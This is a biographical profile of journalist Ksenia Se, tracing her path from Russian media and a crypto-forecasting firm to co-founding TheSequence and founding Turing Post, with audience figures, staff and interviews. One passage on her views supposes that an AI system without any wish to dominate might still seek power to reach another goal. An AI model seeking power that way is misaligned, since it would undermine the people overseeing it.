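# Ksenia Se: from co-founding TheSequence to founding Turing Post

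## How did Ksenia Se come to co-found TheSequence?

Ksenia Se is a journalist and editor who writes about artificial intelligence. In 2023 she founded Turing Post, an online publication about AI, and she is its editor-in-chief. Before that she and the computer scientist Jesus Rodriguez co-founded TheSequence, an email newsletter about AI and machine learning. TheSequence began in July 2020 and publishes short lessons, each on a single concept, paper or tool. Turing Post publishes longer analysis, histories and interviews, and its readers, according to the publication, include engineers, investors and people with no technical training.

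Older profiles call her Ksenia Semenova. The clearest link between the two names is *Ksenia Semenova*, a biography on the website of Track Two, an institute whose board she sits on. It credits Semenova with co-founding The Sequence in 2020 and launching Turing Post "this year". VentureBeat's author page, *Ksenia Se, Turing Post*, lists the same earlier jobs at the same Russian publications as the Semenova profiles. The newsletter directory upcarta's *TheSequence* page lists the second author as "Ksenia Semenova", with the handle @Kseniase_.

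### Russian-language media

She studied journalism, and her first job was in public relations for an art centre in Moscow, she said in October 2023 on Creativity Squared, a podcast about AI and creative work. The host, Helen Todd, introduced her as a former PR director of the city's first contemporary art centre and said her career spanned more than 20 years. Neither of them named the centre or said when she worked there. Stratfor's author page from August 2019, *Ksenia Semenova* (2019), lists more than 15 years in public relations and marketing. By either count, she started by about 2003 or 2004.

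Until 2012 she was chief editor of the New York office of Snob, a Russian magazine. According to Middlebury's event notice *Russian Generation Z*, for a public talk she gave on Russian youth and politics, she covered subjects from sports to politics at Snob and wrote a column about life in New York. It is unclear when she took the post or what she did immediately after it, although Stratfor credited her in 2019 with almost seven years of business development at media, education-technology and financial-technology companies. That would mean she started in business development in late 2012, about when she left Snob.

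In 2014 and 2015 she was a contributing writer for the Institute of Modern Russia, a think tank. Several profiles single out one article from that time, "A New Wave of Emigration: The Best Are Leaving". The institute chose it as one of its ten top analyses of 2015, and an Atlantic Council report later cited it. The article is still on the institute's site under her name, so this job, unlike most of the others, is documented by more than a biographical note.

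The article is also a fair sample of how she worked before she wrote about technology. Russia's state statistics service had counted 203,600 departures in the first eight months of 2014, against 186,400 in the whole of 2013, and newspapers in Russia and abroad had announced a new wave of emigration. Semenova took the number to sociologists and demographers and found much of it unreliable. In 2011 the migration service had lowered the threshold for counting foreigners from twelve months' registration to nine, and it logged them as departures when their registration ran out. Vladimir Mukomel, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told her that an increase of 12,000 people was within the margin of error. The statistics also undercounted departures, because they missed Russians who left on long-stay visas and kept a flat or a business at home. She concluded that nobody knew how many people were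 leaving, and that it mattered more that they were the educated and the enterprising. In the last paragraph she gives her own opinion and criticizes the government harshly.

By 2017 she was editor-in-chief of TheQuestion, a Russian-language site where anyone could post a question for experts or other users to answer. Tonia Samsonova, a former reporter at the radio station Ekho Moskvy, launched it in 2015. At first, her small team called experts and got them to write answers, according to The Bell's *Internet giant Yandex buys former Russian journalist's media start-up*. Later, users wrote most of the answers, and experts posted from their own profiles. The search company Yandex bought the site, which had 30 employees, in March 2019. By then, TheQuestion reported having roughly 700,000 answers and averaging 10 million visitors a month, according to Meduza's *Yandex acquires question-and-answer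 website launched by Russian journalist* (2019).

According to a report from Middlebury's graduate programme in Russian studies, she came to Monterey, California, on "Thursday, October 5" as TheQuestion's editor-in-chief to lecture on social networks and media platforms in Russia. The report gives no year, but between the site's launch and its sale, 5 October fell on a Thursday only once, which implies 2017. She had already hosted a teleconference for the fellows of the programme's first summer symposium on Russia. Her later biographies also mention guest lectures at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow.

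Legal Dialogue's profile *Ksenia Semenova* gives her a different title at TheQuestion, "Global Community Director", and describes her as also writing for Stratfor, a firm that sells geopolitical analysis. Track Two dates her Stratfor work, as an expert on Russia, to 2017–2019, so she may have become community director after her editorship or held both titles at once. Her own later biographies mention only the editorship.

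### Cindicator, and the turn to AI

In 2018 she moved to New York for the second time and joined a company that produced financial analytics on digital currencies. She did not name the company on the podcast, but the description and dates fit Cindicator, a fintech company where she worked, according to both Track Two and Stratfor.

Mikhail Brusov, Yury Lobyncev and Artyom Baranov founded Cindicator, a company that sold forecasts, in 2015. Baranov explained its method in ITMO News' *What is hybrid intelligence*. An app asked a large crowd of volunteers questions about financial assets. The company grouped them by what they forecast well, so a person who kept answering correctly about Facebook went into a Facebook group. It rewarded accurate forecasters in CND, its own crypto token. Machine-learning models then combined the crowd's predictions into indicators for traders, and the company called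 this mixture of people and algorithms "hybrid intelligence". It raised $15 million by selling the tokens in September 2017. Cindicator later reported more than 130,000 analysts, 400,000 predictions a month and an accuracy score of 60 per cent in an award entry, Constellation Research's *Mike Brusov*, but did not explain what the score measured.

Her job there was commercial. As of August 2019, according to Stratfor, she handled partnerships for the forecasting platform and the company's asset-management arm, and sat on its executive committee. She also spoke for the company at Money20/20 and World Crypto Con in the United States, BBVA's Open Summit in Spain, Hong Kong Blockchain Week, and a conference on AI and data science in trading.

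She said on Creativity Squared that her interest in AI began with those talks. She was representing a blockchain business at the conferences and noticed after a while that she was mostly explaining what AI was, which algorithms the company used and what they meant. According to the episode's written summary, she came to AI through reporting on blockchain, but in the transcript she describes a company job, and Stratfor's page supports the transcript. Audiences in 2018 and 2019 still pictured machines that would conquer them or take their jobs. She was thinking of her iPhone and Netflix's recommendations, which already ran on machine learning and which people used every day without much thought.

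She went looking for something to read, first as a beginner and then as a journalist assessing the market. General publications, for which she gave Forbes as an example, pushed stories about killer machines and other fashionable topics. The technical sites she found were Towards Data Science, where practitioners publish tutorials, and KDnuggets, a long-running site on data mining and machine learning. She thought these were extremely useful for people with some experience but hard to get into without it. A publication in between could connect people who wanted to understand the technology with the technology itself. She compared this with her earlier work of building communities and linking "different worlds". TheQuestion, where laypeople put questions to specialists, is a clear example of that work.

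Her survey of the market was informal, and she described it four years later while promoting a publication based on its conclusion. The survey seems fair but incomplete. Her technical examples were written largely by and for people already in the field, but she leaves out the sober explanations of machine learning that general newspapers and magazines also published before 2020.

By 2019 the plan had a name, Turing Post, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines can think. Todd said in her introduction to the episode that the publication was to have digital avatars, articles written by robots and generative art, but "the technology wasn't there yet". This is much stranger than a plain guide for beginners, and the two descriptions do not quite match, though Se may have had both in mind. The account that dates the name to 2019 is from October 2023, some months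 after Se launched a site under that name.

### A smaller start with Jesus Rodriguez

She tried the idea out on people at Columbia University, and their response encouraged her. Then the pandemic ended in-person meetings. Rodriguez, a friend, suggested they start small, with a newsletter. A newsletter needs little money and no site of its own, and Substack, a service that sends newsletters and collects subscriptions, was just becoming popular.

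Rodriguez knew the technical side. He was chief executive of IntoTheBlock, a crypto-analytics company, and chief scientist at Invector Labs. He had worked at Microsoft and gave guest lectures at Columbia. He also wrote for Towards Data Science and KDnuggets, two sites that Se had found too hard for a newcomer. Both founders had come to AI publishing from businesses that applied machine learning to crypto markets, where he was a scientist and executive and she worked in partnerships and public speaking.

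This account, in which the idea for a publication was hers and the newsletter format was his, comes from her interview. Todd, introducing the same episode, says more loosely that the two conceived the newsletter together. *The Introductory Post*, TheSequence's pinned guide for new readers, says only "we started TheSequence in July 2020" and introduces the founders in turn. Rodriguez's biography there doesn't mention how the project began.

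The guide lists her as "Co-founder and editor of TheSequence". Its biography of her mentions her jobs at TheQuestion and Snob but not Cindicator. At some point in the next three years, she began working on the newsletter full-time. After she had founded Turing Post, her profile on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, listed her as responsible for all of TheSequence's sponsor relations, which is closer to her work at Cindicator than to editing.

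### What subscribers received

The newsletter came in a paid part and a free part. TheSequence Edge, the paid one, went out on Tuesdays and Thursdays and cost $5 a month or $50 a year. The guide sets out three subjects for it:

- A machine-learning concept. The guide's examples include transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and federated learning, a way to train one model across many devices without pooling their data.
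- A research paper, reviewed in "comprehensible English".
- A framework or platform and how to use it, such as Weights & Biases, a tool with which engineers keep track of their training experiments.

TheSequence Scope was a free Sunday digest of the week's new papers, product releases, start-ups and their funding, and notable tweets about AI. The founders also wrote free quizzes to go with the Edge lessons, and after every ten quizzes they picked some active participants at random for a prize. According to the guide, interviews would come later, and by the time the directory Sidestack listed the newsletter, the free subscription included interviews with practitioners. The paid subscription had gone up to $6 a month by then, with the annual price unchanged.

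TheSequence's *Announcing Turing Post*, written three years after the 2020 launch, describes the founders' aim as making AI knowledge accessible "in bite-sized pieces", so that a reader could get smarter about the subject in five minutes. The lessons were short and regular, but they may not have suited beginners. A reader who wants to know how to use a tool for tracking experiments is probably already running experiments, and the organisations that the guide lists among its subscribers include Intel, Microsoft, Google AI, MIT and Stanford. This evidence suggests that TheSequence was easier to read than the sites Se had found forbidding, but served much the same people. She had still not made the wider publication she had imagined in 2019. She wanted to move towards it, Rodriguez preferred to keep the newsletter as it was, and they parted.

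### How many people read it

Every audience total for TheSequence comes from the newsletter or its founders, and no outside body audited it. Some of the totals are preserved in newsletter directories, which copied the newsletter's description of itself at different times. These directories are upcarta, Sidestack, InboxReads (*TheSequence*) and Reletter (*TheSequence*).

| Audience | Described as | Source | Date |
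|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | readership | Creativity Squared | "before long" after the 2020 launch |
| over 65,000 | subscribers | TheSequence, introductory post | undated |
| 124,573 | professionals | upcarta | undated |
| over 144,000 | specialists | InboxReads | undated |
| over 160,000 | readership | TheSequence, announcing Turing Post | 2023 |
| 164,000 | subscribers | Creativity Squared | October 2023 |
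| 165,000 | professionals | Sidestack and Reletter | undated; October 2026 |

The undated figures are in order of size, which assumes that the audience was growing. The one date on the upcarta page, June 2022, applies to a reader's recommendation of the newsletter, not to the total beside it.

The labels change from row to row, and "professionals" and "specialists" are promotional words for what are presumably email addresses on a list. Such a list includes both paying subscribers and people who signed up for the free Sunday digest, even if they no longer open the emails. The number who paid is known only roughly, with Reletter listing "thousands of paid subscribers".

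The last row is odd because in October 2026 TheSequence's description still listed its earlier figure of 165,000 professionals, almost the same as three years before, although Rodriguez was still publishing several times a week. Either the list has stopped growing or nobody has updated the description. The earlier growth is more believable because the totals come from several dates and rise steadily. If they are roughly right, the newsletter gained an average of about 4,400 readers a month between July 2020 and mid-2023, the three years in which she and Rodriguez built it together.

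## Why and when did she start Turing Post?

Se started Turing Post in the spring of 2023, after she and Rodriguez disagreed about what TheSequence should become. According to the written notes to her October 2023 interview on Creativity Squared, which give her side, she wanted a site that "would offer more than journalism", a place for people to go, where she could also look at how businesses and artists used AI. Rodriguez wanted TheSequence to continue in the same direction, "and so the duo split up".

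Those are the podcast's words. In the transcript, Se explains how she got the idea for a publication but doesn't mention a disagreement, so the host presumably heard about it off the recording. Rodriguez does not seem to have given his version in public. The closest thing to it is TheSequence's notice announcing Turing Post to its readers. It opens with a defense of the five-minute lesson and cites the newsletter's large readership as "a solid proof we are doing it right". That is consistent with a newsletter that had no plans to change, but it is unclear which founder wrote the notice, and Se, as editor, may have written it.

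Todd gave another reason in her spoken introduction, saying that Se revived her 2019 idea when "the buzz around ChatGPT grew". The two accounts could both be true, since the disagreement would explain why she built the site outside TheSequence, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would explain the timing.

### A gradual parting

She kept working for TheSequence after the split. In October 2023, five months after Turing Post's first issues, Todd introduced her as someone who "currently spearheads partnerships" at TheSequence. The sponsor relations listed on her HackerNoon profile were probably the same job. For a while she ran one AI publication and brought in money for another, although the two competed for sponsors and many of the same readers. The founders probably hadn't fallen out badly, since they agreed to this arrangement.

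The date she gave up this work is unknown. In October 2026 Reletter listed Rodriguez as TheSequence's only author, and an undated Sidestack page also names only him. The Sidestack page includes the newsletters TheSequence recommends, with Turing Post first. Substack lets each newsletter choose its own recommendations, so this looks like goodwill, though Se could have added the entry herself while she still worked there. She still describes herself as TheSequence's co-founder.

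### 2022, May 2023 or June 2023

Turing Post and Se have given different dates for its founding. Turing Post's About page gave the year as 2022 in both June and September 2026. But Se said on the podcast Creativity Squared that "we've started in late June", meaning June 2023, and the podcast's notes repeat her date.

Se numbered the issues of her weekly digest, Froth on the Daydream, so they can be used to check the start date. Turing Post's *FOD#5* (2023) came out on 6 June, Turing Post's *FOD#7* (2023) on 20 June and Turing Post's *FOD#9* (2023) on 4 July. These dates fit a weekly schedule, and counting back puts issue 1 on Tuesday 9 May 2023. However, they are the dates of the Substack copies, and Se described the digest as a Monday publication, so the original may have gone out on 8 May.

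The contents of the first issue agree with the count. In it, Turing Post discussed Warren Buffett's remarks about AI at Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting on 6 May and said a European Parliament committee would vote on the EU's AI Act on 11 May. She must have finished it between those dates.

The same method gives a wrong date if it starts from a much later issue. In the Substack archive of Turing Post's *Froth on the Daydream*, issue 104 is dated 10 June 2025. Counting back 103 weeks puts issue 1 on 20 June 2023, which would seem to support "late June", but issue 7 came out that day. The digest must have missed about six weeks in those two years.

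Turing Post therefore began publishing before late June. When Se spoke in October, she may have meant a later step, such as the undated announcement to TheSequence's readers, or her date may have been wrong by a few weeks.

No published source explains the year 2022. It could refer to her preparation, or to the opening of the X account, which existed before the site's public launch. But if the excitement about ChatGPT prompted her, she had only about a month of 2022 to prepare. The name doesn't explain the year either, because according to Todd she had thought of it in 2019. May 2023 is the best date for the first issue of the digest. The site started then or earlier, because she could have posted an article or two before the digest began.

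### The launch thread

Turing Post launched publicly in a thread on X, most likely in the last third of May, a couple of weeks after the first digest. The surviving copy of the thread has no exact date, but it links to issue 3 of the digest, which by the same count appeared on 22 or 23 May. *FOD#4* followed a week later, and a thread written after that would probably have linked to it instead.

The thread begins by thanking people for their "support, likes, and shares". The account, @TheTuringPost, thus had followers before they had heard of the publication. It then describes four sections that readers could already visit:

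- "Froth on the Daydream", a Monday summary of more than 100 newsletters about AI, machine learning and technology.
- "Corporate Chronicle", profiles of leading AI companies and laboratories, beginning with OpenAI.
- "The History", on the origins of AI in mathematics and natural philosophy. The sample article was about anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as if they were people.
- "Twitter Library", a collection of the account's most useful threads for people who wanted something quick.

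Three more sections were "coming soon". "Foreign AI Affairs" would follow developments in China, Russia, Israel and Europe, another section would feature interviews with educators, and "Community Twist" would carry guest posts. Readers were invited in the thread to send in ideas for the guest posts.

Turing Post was for people "in the AI business", both beginners and experienced professionals, who needed to know where the technology came from and what it was doing to the world. This was a narrower audience than the general readers Se had imagined in 2019. Art isn't among the subjects listed, although the podcast's notes name art and business as the two subjects she had wanted more room for. In about mid-June, someone who was evidently Se wrote on a forum for Flyte, an open-source tool for running machine-learning jobs, that "I've recently started a new publication", Turing Post. The forum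 gives the writer's name only as gorgeous-night-11722. Se was already covering business by then, with profiles of OpenAI and Anthropic that dealt with their finances as well as their research, and she promised a monthly digest on money in AI. She was also looking for readers and guest writers among working engineers.

### A digest of other newsletters

The digest was the most regular of the new sections. A separate thread, Turing Post's *Introducing our new newsletter series*, promoted it with the contents of its first three issues. The digest addressed a problem that hadn't existed when TheSequence began. In about 2018, Se had found little about AI that a beginner could follow. By 2023, there were so many newsletters that keeping up with them took a lot of work. Turing Post claimed that the digest covered over 100 newsletters in its first issue and over 150 by its fourth.

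In issue 1, Turing Post arranged the week's news by person. The longest entry, "Anonymous", dealt with a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that open-source developers were solving problems faster and more cheaply than Google or OpenAI. Se contrasted the reactions of other newsletters. More Entropy said open-source groups had no chance of matching the private companies at training the largest models, while Exponential View raised the concern that open access would make it easier to build malicious ones. She also quoted TheSequence, as one of several newsletters. Se herself thought a large, scattered community of developers might keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands.

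The entry on Buffett is closer to her old article on Russian emigration. Alarmist headlines had said that he compared AI to the atomic bomb. She checked the remark and found he had said only that neither could be uninvented. But her checking was uneven. The same issue lists Jack Clark as being at OpenAI, which he had left to help found Anthropic.

The digest's name comes from a surrealist novel by Boris Vian. According to the first issue, AI felt experimental and surreal, and much of the writing about it was froth. On the podcast, she added that nobody could yet tell which parts of the AI boom would prove solid and which would prove a dream.

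She used the new AI tools to write about them. English is not her first language, and before ChatGPT each article went through several rounds with an editor. By October 2023 she was using ChatGPT, Claude, Bing and Bard side by side, because each gave her a slightly different angle. She would write a short version of a story, add the facts she wanted and have the program combine them. Then she rewrote the result, since she found machine-written text easy to recognise and thought it would all sound alike. For editing, she usually told the program to check the grammar and leave the style alone. She still had people working for her, and this was very different from the 2019 plan for articles written by robots, but it suggests how a small staff could produce so many newsletters every week.

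### Why Turing, and why history

According to the podcast's notes, the name is a homage to Alan Turing. Se did not describe the moment she chose it, but she said she was drawn to Turing as an outcast who thought seriously about machine intelligence before computer science existed as a discipline. That is why his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", appeared in a journal of psychology and philosophy. She found the paper "fantastically contemporary" and said researchers had only just answered some of its questions and were still working on others.

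Her example was the Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer. The computer passes if the person cannot reliably tell them apart. In 2023, Se thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could pass. She did not believe this settled whether machines think, because the test measures imitation and there is no agreed definition of intelligence.

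From this she argued more generally for teaching history. She said that knowing a subject deeply requires studying its past, and that readers who want to see where AI is going need to consider its past and present together. She also saw a practical reason to read old papers, since an idea that earlier researchers had to abandon may be workable now.

The first big test of the argument was a series on the history of large language models. It opened on 16 June 2023 with Turing Post's *The Era of Mechanical Translation and How It Crashed* (2023), which also came out before "late June". The full text, on the main site, starts in 1933, when George Artsrouni and Petr Troyanskii independently patented machines for translating between languages. In 1949 the American scientist Warren Weaver circulated a memorandum that set off research at several US universities. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University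 publicly demonstrated a machine translating Russian into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organisers had carefully picked the 49 sentences it translated. Publicity and a great deal of funding followed, but translation proved much harder than the researchers had expected. In 1966 a critical report by a US government committee nearly halted American research on it for years.

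This history was relevant in 2023 because a carefully prepared demonstration had persuaded people that a hard problem was nearly solved. The fifth and last main episode directly addresses whether the excitement of 2023 was a bubble that could end in another "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. History gives good reason to ask that question but is less useful for answering it, because Se herself blamed the early failures mainly on a lack of computing power, and the companies of 2023 had vastly more of it.

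The series also contained original interviews, according to *The History of LLMs Series*, Turing Post's recap of all the episodes. Tomas Mikolov, who created the word-representation method Word2Vec, said that today's models were "a direct descendant" of an earlier kind of neural language model. He had also developed that earlier kind, so he was not a neutral source. Five practitioners from companies such as Hugging Face and Microsoft gave advice on using open-source models.

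The series has some careless mistakes. The opening article says that 1943, the year of the first artificial neuron model, was "exactly 60 years ago", but it was actually 80. Still, the series is much easier for a newcomer to follow than a lesson on experiment-tracking software, and Se recommended it to Creativity Squared's listeners as "not really technical". According to the recap, the next series would be for machine-learning and AI practitioners, whom TheSequence already served.

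### beehiiv and Substack

Turing Post exists in two places, which can confuse anyone looking for its archive. The footer of the main site, turingpost.com, shows that it runs on beehiiv, a newsletter service that competes with Substack. Todd, who also publishes with beehiiv, recommended it during the interview, but Se did not say there why she chose it over Substack, where she had spent three years with TheSequence.

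The second edition is at turingpost.substack.com. Reletter's *Turing Post* lists it with Se as the author, and her biography there directs readers to the main site. The Substack edition carries many of the same articles, including the numbered digest, but its digest section has gaps, such as the one between issue 82 on 8 January 2025 and the next entry on 1 April. Issue 4 is free on the main site to anyone who signs up, while the Substack copies of issues 5, 7 and 9 are for paying subscribers. Se told Creativity Squared in October 2023 that Turing Post had 30,000 readers, but did not say whether that figure covered one edition or both.

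## How has Turing Post grown, and what does she do there now?

By its own count, Turing Post grew from about 30,000 readers in October 2023 to more than 115,000 subscribers in September 2026. Se is still its editor-in-chief and works with a small staff. She writes the weekly digest, interviews researchers and founders, and makes videos.

### Subscribers

As with TheSequence, no outside body audits these totals. Turing Post repeats the latest total at the foot of its pages, including *Recommendations*, its list of other newsletters. Conferences also include it in their profiles of Se, as the AI conference HumanX does. Turing Post does not date its totals, so the dates below are when each page carried the figure.

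| Date | Audience | Described as | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 30,000 | readers | Creativity Squared |
| August 2025 | over 85,000 | professionals | Turing Post |
| 14 December 2025 | over 100,000 | professionals | Turing Post |
| 17 December 2025 | over 90,000 | professionals | HumanX |
| April 2026 | over 100,000 | professionals | Turing Post |
| June 2026 | over 110,000 | subscribers | Turing Post |
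| September 2026 | over 115,000 | subscribers | Turing Post |
| November 2026 | over 115,000 | professionals | Turing Post |

The two December figures conflict, probably because one is older. HumanX's profile reuses most of a text that Turing Post had on its site in August, with the total increased to 90,000. Se presumably sent the updated version to the organisers in the autumn.

If Turing Post began in late June 2023, as Se said, it gained roughly 7,500 readers a month in its first four months. Counting from the first digest in early May, the rate is nearer 6,000. Growth then slowed to about 2,400 a month, with 85,000 subscribers added between October 2023 and September 2026. The monthly average was about the same before and after August 2025. The totals are too rough to show more detail, because Turing Post seems to raise them in steps of 5,000 and sometimes leaves them unchanged for months.

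TheSequence grew faster. After three years it claimed over 160,000 readers, and Turing Post claimed 110,000 at about the same age. But Turing Post entered a much more crowded market.

The announcement to TheSequence's readers may explain the fast start. If one in ten of them had signed up, that would have brought in 16,000 people, more than half of the October total. No published figures show how many did. Her follower count on X at the launch is also unknown, and the surviving copy of the launch thread doesn't include it.

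In mid-2026, the directories Reletter and Sidestack both listed the Substack edition's claim of "over 95,000 readers". This is probably an old total for the whole publication from late 2025, when the number was between 90,000 and 100,000. If it were a separate list, Turing Post would have had more than 200,000 subscribers and would surely have advertised that.

Turing Post has also advertised who its readers are. In August 2025 the text on its site began "Jensen Huang reads Turing Post. Eric Schmidt does too." Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The text also named the three founders of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the HumanX profile added the investor Marc Andreessen. These are the publication's own claims, made without a quotation from any of the people named. In November 2025 Se called Schmidt "our reader and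 supporter" but didn't explain how he had supported it.

### Her work as editor

Se's author profile at the publisher O'Reilly describes her as "founder, editor, and lead writer". The HumanX conference listed her as a speaker for April 2026 with the title "AI Inferencer", a play on the name of her interview series. She also speaks and moderates at other industry conferences, including Ai4.

She still writes the digest. Turing Post's archive lists 12 issues of Froth on the Daydream between 15 September and 8 December 2025, all under her name, nine published on Mondays and three on Tuesdays. The section's subtitle is still "what other AI newsletters are talking about – in 3 minutes", but the digest now takes longer than that to read. The issue of 10 November 2025 opens with an editorial, followed by company news, new models, robotics datasets and 14 research papers sorted by subject, with stars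 beside the ones she recommends.

Turing Post also publishes a technical explainer in its AI 101 series every Wednesday and an interview every Friday. The Monday digest is free and carries a paid sponsor message near the top, while paying subscribers get the longer articles in full. In March 2026 the sponsor was Teleport, which sells software for controlling what AI agents can access. That month, Turing Post also asked readers to send the newsletter to a friend as "the simplest way to keep the Monday digests free".

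In Attention Span, the video series she produces, Se discusses the meaning of one event or public statement at a time. A November 2025 episode was about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had denied wanting a government bailout while outlining $1.4 trillion of spending on infrastructure. Se compared that spending with the roughly $30 billion she expected OpenAI to make that year. An episode Turing Post promoted the next month was about Ilya Sutskever, once the best-known believer in making models ever larger. He now often answered "I don't know", although investors had given his new company $3 billion. Se suggested his uncertainty might be a healthy sign.

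### Inference

Se began publishing interviews within months of the launch. The earliest in Turing Post's *Interviews with Innovators*, a list that runs to May 2025, is with OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, from September 2023. In July 2024 she talked to Petr Ermakov about YandexGPT, a language model from Yandex, which had bought TheQuestion. The series name Inference, the machine learning term for the stage at which a trained model produces its answers, first appears in the list in March 2025.

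According to its Apple Podcasts page, every episode of Turing Post's show *Inference* begins with a question of the form "When will we…?" Ksenia Se used that form in spring 2025, asking when people would stop coding and when they would speak without language barriers. By March 2026 she had dropped it from the titles, and the episodes ran from 10 to 47 minutes.

Much of the 2026 series is about open models. The companies that make them publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and adapt it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, opened the series in January by discussing when switching to open models makes business sense. Se interviewed Olive Song, a senior researcher at the Chinese lab MiniMax, at nine on a Sunday evening in Beijing, while Song was waiting for experiment results, and first asked her whether everyone at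 the company worked like that. Song also described how her team had examined a model layer by layer when a training run would not converge, and had traced the fault to numerical precision in the output layer.

Se used what she had heard in these conversations when she interviewed Ioannis Antonoglou, the chief technology officer of Reflection AI. He had helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind. His start-up had raised $2 billion in October 2025 and promised an open model as good as the best closed ones, but had not released it.

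According to Turing Post's transcript, her questions were short and polite, and for the hardest ones she relied on other people's words. She read out a March 2025 statement by Lightspeed, an investor, that Reflection was working to "solve autonomous coding", and asked Antonoglou what he had had to rewrite in the year since. He said that the company had found no Western open model strong enough to train further, so it was building one from scratch. She told him she was concerned that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who argues for open models, does not use them himself. He replied that people want the best model available, so someone has to make an open model that good. When she asked how his model was coming along, he promised "lots of incredible things" later in the year. When she asked for examples, he talked about the company's goals.

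She wrote above the transcript, "I left this conversation more skeptical than I expected." She made her main criticism in an analysis that Turing Post published on 8 March 2026, where she checked what Reflection had released. Nobody could join the waiting list for Asimov, its tool for understanding large codebases, because the link led to an old blog post. Its Hugging Face page had no public models or datasets. Reflection had started with a coding product that it could have sold and improved, but had put it aside for a much bigger project. She called this "the slowest possible road in the fastest market". She thought the founders could certainly build a strong open model, but their rivals already had products and revenue, and Reflection seemed to depend on raising more money.

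Reflection announced its model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Turing Post then added an update above the March article and kept the original text for comparison. It acknowledged that Beam "changes one important conclusion", since Reflection was no longer a company with billions in backing and no public model. Correcting a seven-month-old judgment is good practice, and few newsletters do it. Beam does not refute her main argument, because she had doubted the company's speed and business more than its ability. But she had also written that promising so much and publishing so little was starting to read as "either arrogance or delusion, or both", which now seems too harsh.

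### The people she works with

Turing Post's staff list had three names in June 2026, those of Se, Alyona Vert and Will Schenk. By September it had five.

Vert joined Turing Post in April 2024 and is its editor and social media manager. She trained in aircraft control systems at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, where she researched helicopter dynamics. She now writes structured explanations of technical systems and research papers. Her engineering background lets her give Se some of the technical help that Se got from Rodriguez at TheSequence.

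Schenk, who is Se's husband according to O'Reilly, runs TheFocus.AI, which builds AI systems for large companies. He previously founded HappyFunCorp, a studio that made more than 300 apps. He and Se write The Org Age of AI, a series on how organisations adopt AI. They produced six instalments in the first half of 2026, and Turing Post calls the series one of its most popular.

The series starts from a common complaint that companies have powerful models but can't see a return on the money. Se and Schenk answer that a company has to redesign its workflows, the steps by which work gets done, because a better model won't fix the problem. It must write down what its experts know, what its business rules are and how to check a result, in a form that software can use. They provide a five-level scale for judging a company's progress. In the fourth instalment, they argue that no established company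 has finished this redesign, because decades of unwritten habits and office politics are hard to untangle. The sixth covers workflows in which AI produces, tests and improves its own work without a person checking each step. If such a workflow learns from a bad measure of success, it will repeat the same mistake faster each time.

That last warning is the most useful part of the series. The general argument is plausible, but Schenk has a commercial interest in it because his firm sells this kind of redesign. Turing Post describes his business in his biography, so readers who look there can take that into account.

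The two newer people on the list are a search strategist, who joined in 2026 after nearly 20 years in marketing and public relations, and a design lead. The strategist works to bring in readers from search engines. The design lead works on the site's look and navigation as Turing Post grows from a newsletter into what it calls "a broader editorial platform". Parts of some articles already seem written with search in mind. The Reflection interview has a "Quick answer" near the top, and the analysis ends with questions that people might type into Google, such as whether they can invest in the company.

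### Her views on AI, and the editorial rules

Se gave her fullest account of her views on AI in the October 2023 interview with Creativity Squared. She warned against describing machines in human terms, such as calling a chatbot "she" or saying that it hears and thinks, because researchers might then look only for human-like abilities and miss others. She admitted that she had no better vocabulary to offer, and she used human terms herself in the same interview when she mentioned the words that ChatGPT "likes to use" and compared her AI tools to a team of people. She also said she was inclined to believe that machines can think, because an algorithm can work through a task.

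She reasoned similarly about the fear that machines will try to dominate people. She saw wanting to dominate as a human trait and found no reason to assume that a machine would share it. In her view, people fear finding their own worst qualities in machines and would do better to work on those qualities. This is a fair reply to films such as *Ex Machina*, which she was discussing with Todd. It is less convincing as a general answer, since a system with no desire for power might still seek it to reach some other goal.

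She worried about companies developing AI therapists and AI friends, an idea she found "very scary". She accepted such tools as support, much as drivers use satellite navigation, but not as a replacement for other people. She said that children learn empathy from being with people, and that yelling at Siri may let out some anger but isn't therapy. Otherwise she was optimistic. She expected AI to extend what people can do, and compared its arrival to the spread of reading and writing.

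By June 2026 Turing Post had written editorial rules. It says there are five, but lists six:

- **Clarity over hype:** explain how things work and why they matter, so that a researcher and a reader with no technical training both learn something.
- **Context over novelty:** place each development in a longer technical, economic and historical story.
- **Depth with selectivity:** cover fewer topics in more detail.
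- **Operational relevance:** concentrate on what readers can use, build or decide today.
- **Skeptical curiosity:** examine breakthroughs and narratives with equal care.
- **Continuity over noise:** build knowledge through series.

The second rule is close to what she told Todd about history, and Turing Post says elsewhere that "History matters because it explains momentum." None of the six rules covers describing machines in human terms, which Turing Post does freely. For instance, it defines an AI-native enterprise as one that AI can "understand, operate, and improve". Either she has changed her mind about such language or, as she half admitted in 2023, it is too hard to avoid.

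She has become more emphatic about the value of AI as a tool. In the editorial of 10 November 2025, Turing Post introduced Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that carries out scientific research by itself. Se said she felt "a little bit sorry" for scientists who refuse to use AI and compared them to people who turn down a microscope and use their grandmother's magnifying glass. She liked that Kosmos links each finding to the code and papers behind it, so that people can check it. She contrasted this with her experience of ChatGPT, whose answers on health could change a lot from one day to the next.

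The comparison to a microscope is generous, since only about 79 per cent of Kosmos's results replicate, by the figure she quoted. Of the seven findings she described, three reproduced unpublished work by people, and scientists were still checking the other four. She reported all of this, but her tone was much warmer than in the article on Reflection, where she had also questioned the company's commercial plans. She rightly told readers that Schmidt supports both Kosmos and Turing Post, though the disclosure makes the difference in tone more noticeable.

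### Track Two

Se also sits on the board of Track Two, the Californian institute that arranged unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviet citizens during the Cold War. She told Todd in 2023 that her two passions were citizen diplomacy and AI. She is writing a book about the institute's history and, according to O'Reilly, is using archives, interviews and newly uncovered material on Soviet–American exchange programmes. Track Two mentioned the book in the year Turing Post launched, and O'Reilly still described her as writing it in June 2026.
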